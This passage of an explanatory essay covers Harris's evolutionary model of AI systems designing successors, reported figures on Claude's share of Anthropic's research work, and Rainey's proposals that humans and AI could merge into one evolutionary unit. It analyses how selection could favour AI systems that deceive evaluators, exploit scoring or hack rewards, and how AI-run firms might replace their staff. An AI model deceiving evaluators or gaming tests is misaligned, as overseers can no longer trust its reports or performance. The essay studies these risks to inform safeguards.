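Each program is named by its history of changes, with 1 for an improvement and 0 for a deterioration. Program 11 improved twice and has a fitness of 1.75. Program 10 improved and then got worse, so its fitness is 1.25. In this example, a program's lineage exponent equals the highest fitness its descendants can approach. The exponent is 2 for program 11 but only 1.5 for program 10, because the remaining changes are too small to make up for its one bad step. Program 10's lineage is therefore doomed, even though the program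 is fitter than the original and can have still fitter descendants.

The first five generations work out as follows:

| Generation | Share descended from program 1 | Share descended from program 11 | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 90% | 53% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 96% | 63% | 1.55 |
| 5 | 98% | 72% | 1.62 |

After enough generations, almost every program will descend from program 11, later from program 111, and so on. Mean fitness approaches 2, though no program ever reaches it. Selection alone raises mean fitness, because new programs are as likely to be worse than their designers as better. In the Price equation, this means the transmission term is zero.

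### Why fitness can fall

Fitness doesn't rise on every tree. If each program designs exactly one successor, with half its own fitness, the tree is a single line along which fitness falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and on towards zero. The people who hand out computing power can't prevent this, because they can choose only among existing designs, and each generation has just one.

Harris admits that it seems strange for a capable AI to design a worse successor, but points out that a temporary fall in fitness may be necessary for later success. An AI might also make mistakes, and the mathematics allows a long series of them.

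Giving every program at least a 10% chance of designing a successor as fit as itself is too weak a safeguard. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least 10% of the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach. If that maximum is 2, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2, and mean fitness may keep rising and falling for ever. A good design that passes on its quality only one time in ten may disappear before it brings any benefit.

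### Locked copies

Harris therefore introduces a stronger condition, η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Developers might arrange this by reserving a tenth of each program's allocation for an unmodified version that they bar from designing anything new. The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar purpose.

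If locking holds and the fitness that programs can reach has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to that limit. The share of programs that fall short of it by any given amount shrinks to zero.

The proof divides the population into two groups, using a fitness threshold just below the limit. For example, if the limit is 2 and η is 10%, the threshold could be 1.9. The elite group then contains every locked copy with a fitness above 1.9, and the other group contains everything else.

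- The elite group grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. Some program on the tree must have a fitness above 1.9, since the limit is 2, and once it has left a locked copy, that copy's line keeps its fitness for ever.
- The other group grows by a factor of at most 1.9. Its members with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't add to it any faster than that. Its fitter members, which are not locked, lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the elite group, so they add at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
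- The elite group therefore takes over. The same argument works for 1.99, 1.999 and any other threshold below 2, so mean fitness must approach 2.

The proof establishes where the population ends up, but not how fast it gets there. If the best locked copies have a fitness of 1.95 and start as one millionth of the population, they may need about 530 generations to become as numerous as the rest. The limit also depends on the starting point, because it is the highest fitness that descendants of the original program can reach. A much better design does not affect the limit if none of those descendants would ever propose it.

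If fitness has no upper limit, failures can make up most of the population even when programs produce locked copies of themselves. Suppose that 10% of the best program's offspring are locked copies, 1% are a far fitter new program and 89% are failures with zero fitness. If the offspring of each new best program outnumber those of all earlier programs, failures make up nearly 89% of every generation, even as mean fitness rises without limit. Harris doesn't know whether mean fitness could repeatedly fall back to low values in such cases. He suggests that people may want to keep fitness bounded, which they could do by capping the computing power that any program's successors receive.

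Locking also makes the population less adaptable. Harris proves that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, so almost none of the programs can still redesign themselves. This is harmless if people always want the same thing, but if they begin to want something else, the locked copies can't respond, and there may be very few adaptable programs left. The condition also requires a locked copy to keep its fitness for ever, so it fails if old models become less useful as people's needs change.

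### From fitness to usefulness

In Harris's model, selection acts on the fitness of AI systems, which can differ from the usefulness that people care about. Programs with the same fitness may vary in usefulness, but each level of fitness has an average usefulness. Harris also assumes that the usefulness of the whole population is the sum of what its programs contribute.

Under locking with bounded fitness, Harris proves that expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness of programs at the highest fitness, provided that average usefulness has no sudden jumps as fitness changes and can't be infinitely bad. Programs with lower fitness may still be more useful on average. For example, if average usefulness rises to 10 at a fitness of 1.5 and then drops to 4 at the maximum of 2, perhaps because the top programs have learned to exploit the scoring, selection moves the population past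 the peak and expected usefulness converges to 4.

The result can fail if rare catastrophes are bad enough. Harris considers a case where a single program with a fitness of zero would be infinitely bad. Any chance of such a program, however small, then makes expected usefulness infinitely negative, no matter how good the other programs are.

Even if the harm is finite, a guarantee about the distant future is of limited use, because nobody can undo a catastrophe that happens before the population has converged. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first generation and halves in each one after that. It soon becomes negligible, but there is still a 19% chance of a catastrophe at some point. If the risk falls more slowly, to 5% in the second generation, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth and so on, it also approaches zero, but a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

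### Why deception can be maximised too

Suppose people allocate computing power by judging how useful a program seems. Harris divides such a program's fitness into a part that comes from being useful and a part that comes from deceiving its evaluators. Deception here covers whatever leads people to overrate a program. It doesn't imply intention, and Harris thinks it unhelpful to attribute intentions to programs in this context.

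If usefulness can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, and one program can achieve both maximums, the highest possible fitness is 13. Under locking, mean fitness approaches 13, which requires both parts to approach their maximums, because a population that stayed one unit short on deception could never exceed 12. Selection therefore produces AI systems that are as useful and as deceptive as possible.

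The assumption that one program can be both fully useful and fully deceptive matters. If each unit of deception reduced usefulness by half a unit, a fully deceptive program would earn 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 units and still beat an honest one with 10. People would then get more deception and less usefulness. If each unit of deception reduced usefulness by two units, the fully deceptive program would earn only 7, and selection would favour honesty.

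The result follows almost directly from the disputed assumption that successful deception adds to fitness. Boudry denies that a model's lies affect its future copies. If he is right, the deceptive part of fitness is zero and there is nothing to maximise, but it is positive if flattery helps a model to spread.

### Rewarding only objective tasks

As a provisional remedy, Harris proposes taking human judgement out of reproduction. Developers would allocate computing power according to performance on a well-defined task that a computer can score. A program would then gain nothing by charming evaluators. He concedes that programs could still get high scores without doing what the task was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

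This would work best where the score very closely matches what people want, as when a computer checks whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether a program sorts a list correctly. An automatic test can be a poor proxy for anything harder to define, and selection will favour AIs that exploit whatever the test leaves out. The test itself may also be faulty, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. An objective score removes the advantage of fooling people, but it doesn't rule out deception, since Volkswagen's software cheated an emissions test that involved no human judgement.

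An objective test also doesn't reward honesty. Honesty may survive by luck if it doesn't affect a program's score, but selection removes it if it lowers the score. Developers could add human reviewers who reject dishonest programs, but programs that can fool the reviewers would then have an advantage again.

Even if a company chooses its next model by objective tests, it buys computing power with money from customers and investors, who judge AI systems by how useful they seem. A company with more persuasive products could afford more computing power and produce more successors. A remedy would therefore have to cover the industry's funding as well as each laboratory's choice of models.

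### What the model leaves out

Harris describes his model as extremely simplified. His programs don't communicate, form coalitions or compete strategically. They can't adapt their designs to other programs or to people's behaviour, and people don't respond to them. The model's tree structure also rules out merging two programs or reusing part of an old one, although AI developers constantly borrow from one another.

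Harris's model therefore leaves out several mechanisms from the earlier examples. A program's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is, so selection can't protect variety as it did in the still vials. Parasites like those in Tierra and arms races like those in Core War can't arise either. The conclusion that fitness settles at a maximum may depend on these omissions, since a design that beats its current rivals may lose to later ones.

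The model also ignores chance in small populations. It tracks average quantities, so half a unit of a program can start a lineage as well as a whole unit can. In reality, the reckless lineage described above could easily end after a few unlucky designs.

Harris's model meets one of Cowen's two demands, because people's choices determine fitness. It doesn't include the other, contracts that reward AI systems for good results, because its programs can't respond to incentives. The equations work with any source of fitness, so they would still apply if people lost control of computing power. But nobody could then impose an objective test or a cap, so Harris's proposals assume that breeders remain in charge.

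### How far AI systems already design their successors

The best public figures on how much AI systems contribute to their own development come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026, it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed and that Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

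More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, level 5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help. An AI system that designs its own successor in Harris's sense would have to do something similar.

Anthropic's method gives some reason for caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also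 look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level.

Anthropic's stock market filing, as described by Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, contains similar evidence. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the company says that each version helps to build the next. But writing code is different from deciding what to build. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, feedback or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

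METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since checked part of this account, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that the models' autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

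Readers can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts as a way to avoid giving others a guide to going faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that, in METR's view, AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

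Harris's premise therefore holds only in part. Claude does much of the work of building its successor, but people still make many of the decisions about what it will be like. In his model, people influence only which designs receive computing power, whereas at Anthropic they also influence the designs themselves. This gives them more control than the people in his model have, as long as they understand the work well enough to direct it.

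The other half of the premise, that many designs compete in a branching population, is harder to judge from such figures. The automation index measures how much of the work AI does, but not how many alternative designs it produces or how people choose among them. A company that replaces each model with a single successor resembles the tree with only one line, where there are no alternatives to select from and the outcome depends entirely on the quality of the next design. Selection would matter more if Claude proposed many complete successors and Anthropic ran them side by side, or if rival companies' models designed their own successors and competed for the same customers.

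## Rainey's proposal that humans and AI could become one evolutionary unit

Harris's programs can't merge, but some of the largest changes in the history of life began when separate lineages joined. The biologist Paul Rainey, whose experiments with bacteria in still vials and with the genetic switch were described earlier, thinks humans and AI could join in a similar way. People would then become part of a larger evolutionary unit instead of losing out to AI competitors.

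### How separate lineages become one

In the major transitions that Szathmáry studies, entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces, which biologists call an evolutionary individual. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares the result to a set of Russian dolls. A honeybee colony contains bees, which contain cells, which contain chromosomes.

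The closest parallel to a merger of humans and AI is the complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend. It arose when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, began to live together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) write in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that the microbes' relationship was probably loose at first and possibly hostile. Over time the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

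Joining two lines of descent changes what selection favours. Suppose a microbe can pass to its host's offspring or spread to unrelated hosts. A mutation makes it spread to unrelated hosts 50% more often but leaves its host with 20% fewer offspring. If $v$ is the share of the microbe's copies that normally pass from parent to offspring, the mutation spreads when

$$0.8v + 1.5(1 - v) > 1$$

That is true if $v$ is below about 71%. Above that, the microbe does better by sparing its host. If it can reach the next generation only through the host's offspring, $v$ is 100%, and whatever reduces the host's reproduction also reduces the microbe's. The alignment is never perfect, because the parts of a whole can still compete with each other. A cancer cell, for example, multiplies at the body's expense.

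### Heredity from outside

Before the two microbes met, each could reproduce by itself, but they could not reproduce as a pair. Selection can act on pairs only if they produce new pairs that resemble them, so explaining that ability by selection among pairs would be circular. Rainey's solution is "ecological scaffolding", in which outside arrangements supply reproduction and heredity before the unit has its own.

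He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface but can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, and the gaps between reeds keep the mats apart. When a mat sinks, as in the still vials, a cell from another mat settles on the bare reed and founds a new mat like the one it left. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although the bacteria have evolved nothing for that purpose. Slower-growing cells can therefore win in the long run if they make a sticky material that holds the mat together.

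Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested scaffolding on a partnership between two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They started 60 communities with equal numbers of each strain, which made the communities look yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mix and started two new communities from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each new community. After 35 rounds, the yellow communities persisted. When the researchers instead chose the surviving communities at random, the faster-growing green strain took over.

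The experiment shows that an outside rule can preserve a partnership that would otherwise collapse, but not that the partners can evolve their own way of staying together. For that, Rainey relies on a mathematical model in which the two types evolved interactions that corrected an uneven mix. Offspring communities in the model continued to resemble their parents after the outside rule ended.

### Copying a parent's AI to a child's device

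Rainey proposed in 2023 that a society could require everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each of their children. Humans already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices don't reproduce, but this copying would let a person and their AI leave descendants as a pair. Selection could then favour pairs that worked well together. The AI would not have to become part of human DNA.

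The scheme requires only that interactions between people and AI affect fitness and that offspring inherit those interactions. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" because phones already influence people's health and choice of partners, and parents often pass on old phones, with their apps, to their children.

Hammers also affect their owners' fitness, and people pass on the designs. But AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its owner and change what it does in response, so Rainey expects people and AI to become dependent on each other much faster.

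Rainey also expects inheriting an AI from one parent to be more effective than inheriting one from each. He compares AIs to mitochondria, which in most species come from one parent. If a child inherited mitochondria from both, the two kinds could compete inside the child's cells, and one could crowd out the other even if it harmed the child. Two inherited AIs might compete in the same way.

### From a global AI to three routes

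In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, turned from personal devices to a global AI. They describe a system that doesn't reproduce but persists by becoming embedded throughout society, and probably modifies its own code as circumstances change. In the extreme case, it would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, and people would supply energy, bodies and children. Rainey and Hochberg admit that the comparison with the complex cell is imperfect, because AI began as a human creation, like farming and language, and not as an independent lineage.

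*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) builds on this difference to describe a general process, the autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces a new component from within and then incorporates it into its own reproduction. Such a component can instead become a separate lineage, as happened with a cancer in Tasmanian devils that began in the cells of one animal and now spreads between animals, harming them. In some experiments with bacteria, by contrast, mutant cells that exploited simple groups also helped to found new groups, and so became part of how the groups reproduced.

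A human–AI combination would count as a new individual only if such combinations varied, produced further combinations and passed on their differences. Rainey considers three routes:

| Route | What reproduces | Could it create a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| AI as lasting infrastructure | Humans only | No, it only changes selection on humans |
| Self-copying AI that forms partnerships with people | Humans and AI separately at first | Yes, if the two become reliably linked |
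| AI that children inherit from their parents | Human and AI together | Yes, and this is the clearest candidate |

The infrastructure route comes closest to creating an individual if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, Rainey says, the combination would largely fall outside the definition of an individual unless it reproduced as a whole.

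These conditions weaken the 2025 proposal. A global AI could change which people have the most children, as farming did, but a single system that never reproduces leaves no population of human–AI combinations for selection to act on. Rainey's newer paper is also more cautious in tone. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), it uses AI as a thought experiment about how people could recognise a transition, and doesn't predict that one will happen.

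### Slow parents and fast updates

Partners can merge even if they reproduce at different speeds. The red and green bacteria divided many times between rounds of selection on communities. But each round of selection on parents and children who share an AI would take about 25 years. At that rate, the 35 rounds in the bacterial experiment would take 875 years, and someone might have to enforce the copying rule for much of that time. Even if one kind of human–AI pair left 10% more descendants per generation than another, and the two started in equal numbers, it would take about 1,800 years to outnumber the other 1,000 to 1.

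Developers would keep changing the AI in the meantime. Suppose, as in the earlier example about values, that a new model appeared every six months and kept 95% of what distinguished one family's AI from another's. After the 50 updates in one human generation, the child would inherit only about 8% of the original differences. Selection among families could have little effect if updates kept erasing the differences between their AIs.

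There may be few differences between people to begin with, because millions of them use the same model. The differences are mostly in stored memories, settings and habits of use. Selection could act on these if they had a large and lasting effect on how many children people had, but nobody has shown that they do.

A more serious problem is that companies own the AI and sell access to anyone, whether or not they have children. In the inequality above, this puts $v$ close to zero, so the market can favour an AI that attracts users even if it leaves them with fewer children. For example, a virtual companion that made people less interested in finding a partner could spread widely. Rainey's copying rule would align the AI's success with its users' only if it also stopped people from switching to a rival product, and companies from finding new users outside the families they already served.

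Rainey also doubts that the information parents passed on could ever be free of outside influence. His worst case is a state or religious group forcing everyone to use algorithms that serve its own goals.

Cultural selection could work much faster. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human–AI pairs might become a new unit of selection because ideas now move easily between people and machines. It warns that the pressures on such pairs could become "increasingly opaque to human values". Others could copy a pair's successful habits within weeks, but the habits would then be reproducing rather than the people.

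### Firms that copy themselves

With AI, a firm could reproduce much faster than a family. Firms vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring, because training people and transferring an organisation's structure are expensive. Rainey suggests that AI could change this by storing a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in a form that is easy to copy. The copy could recruit new people elsewhere and found a business much like its parent.

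Schönfeldt develops this idea in a short preliminary analysis, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. He argues that firms where people and AI agents work as colleagues might outcompete firms staffed only by people. Each mixed firm would need resources to found others, so selection would favour those that earned enough to do so and passed on what made them successful. Copying a file would also reduce a problem Yudkowsky identified, which is that new firms lose too many of their parents' practices for improvements to accumulate.

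This route avoids the slow pace of human generations only because human reproduction plays no part in it. Employees' children don't inherit their jobs, and employees can resign. The AI and the routines would reproduce, while each new firm would hire its people from outside. Such a firm could be a new evolutionary individual, but people would be more like a resource it needed than a part that reproduced with it. Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people by how well they comply with the AI's routines. That could change working life long before it affected human evolution.

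Integration could also turn into replacement. The complex cell kept its mitochondria because it needed the energy they supplied. A firm that found a cheaper substitute for its staff would have no such reason to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger.

### What people might gain and lose

Rainey writes that the parts have lost autonomy in every known major transition. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. He warns that people could end up in a similar position. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the combined unit regardless of where its parts came from.

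Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" from an evolutionary perspective, since earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a more complex and stable organisation isn't necessarily a better one, and a mitochondrion, unlike a person, presumably has no wellbeing to lose. When biologists say that a transition aligns the interests of the parts, they mean reproductive interests, so a person could have many children and belong to a thriving human–AI unit but still be miserable.

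Rainey judged a different transition more harshly, one in which human groups would evolve to resemble beehives. Most people would never reproduce and would serve a single breeding line. He thought this extremely unlikely and called it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive now. A merger with AI need not stop anyone from having children, so it would be less bad in that respect. But both are open to the objection that people would live mainly for the benefit of a larger unit.

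The merger that produced the complex cell made possible an enormous range of animals and plants, so merging can greatly increase the variety of larger units. But the parts within each unit tend to specialise. A body contains many types of cell, most of which can do far less on their own than a free-living microbe can. People in a human–AI unit might likewise come to differ more from one another while each led a narrower life.

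Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a group can become a unit of selection without becoming a single mind. He describes five levels of integration, from using a tool to sharing a system of memories that the person and AI jointly maintain and revise. Nobody has shown that the highest level exists. Depending on an AI isn't enough to reach it, since someone may be lost without navigation software that remains entirely outside their mind. If a human–AI unit evolved without a shared mind, the unit itself couldn't enjoy its success, and that success would be valuable only if it benefited the separate people in it, or perhaps the AI.

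Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of integration in AI's influence on education, careers and partner choice, and in people's reliance on it for memory and decisions. They consider independently evolving AI a danger, as do Szathmáry and his co-authors, who fear it could begin a new stage in the history of life, according to The Brighter Side of News. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how governments and other institutions shape it.

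The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) calls for people to steer towards cooperative integration while keeping human agency. These aims conflict if integration means a major transition. Shi, for instance, wants people to be able to reject or delete what an AI remembers for them. That would protect their independence, but it would also let them break the chain of inheritance that a new evolutionary individual depends on.
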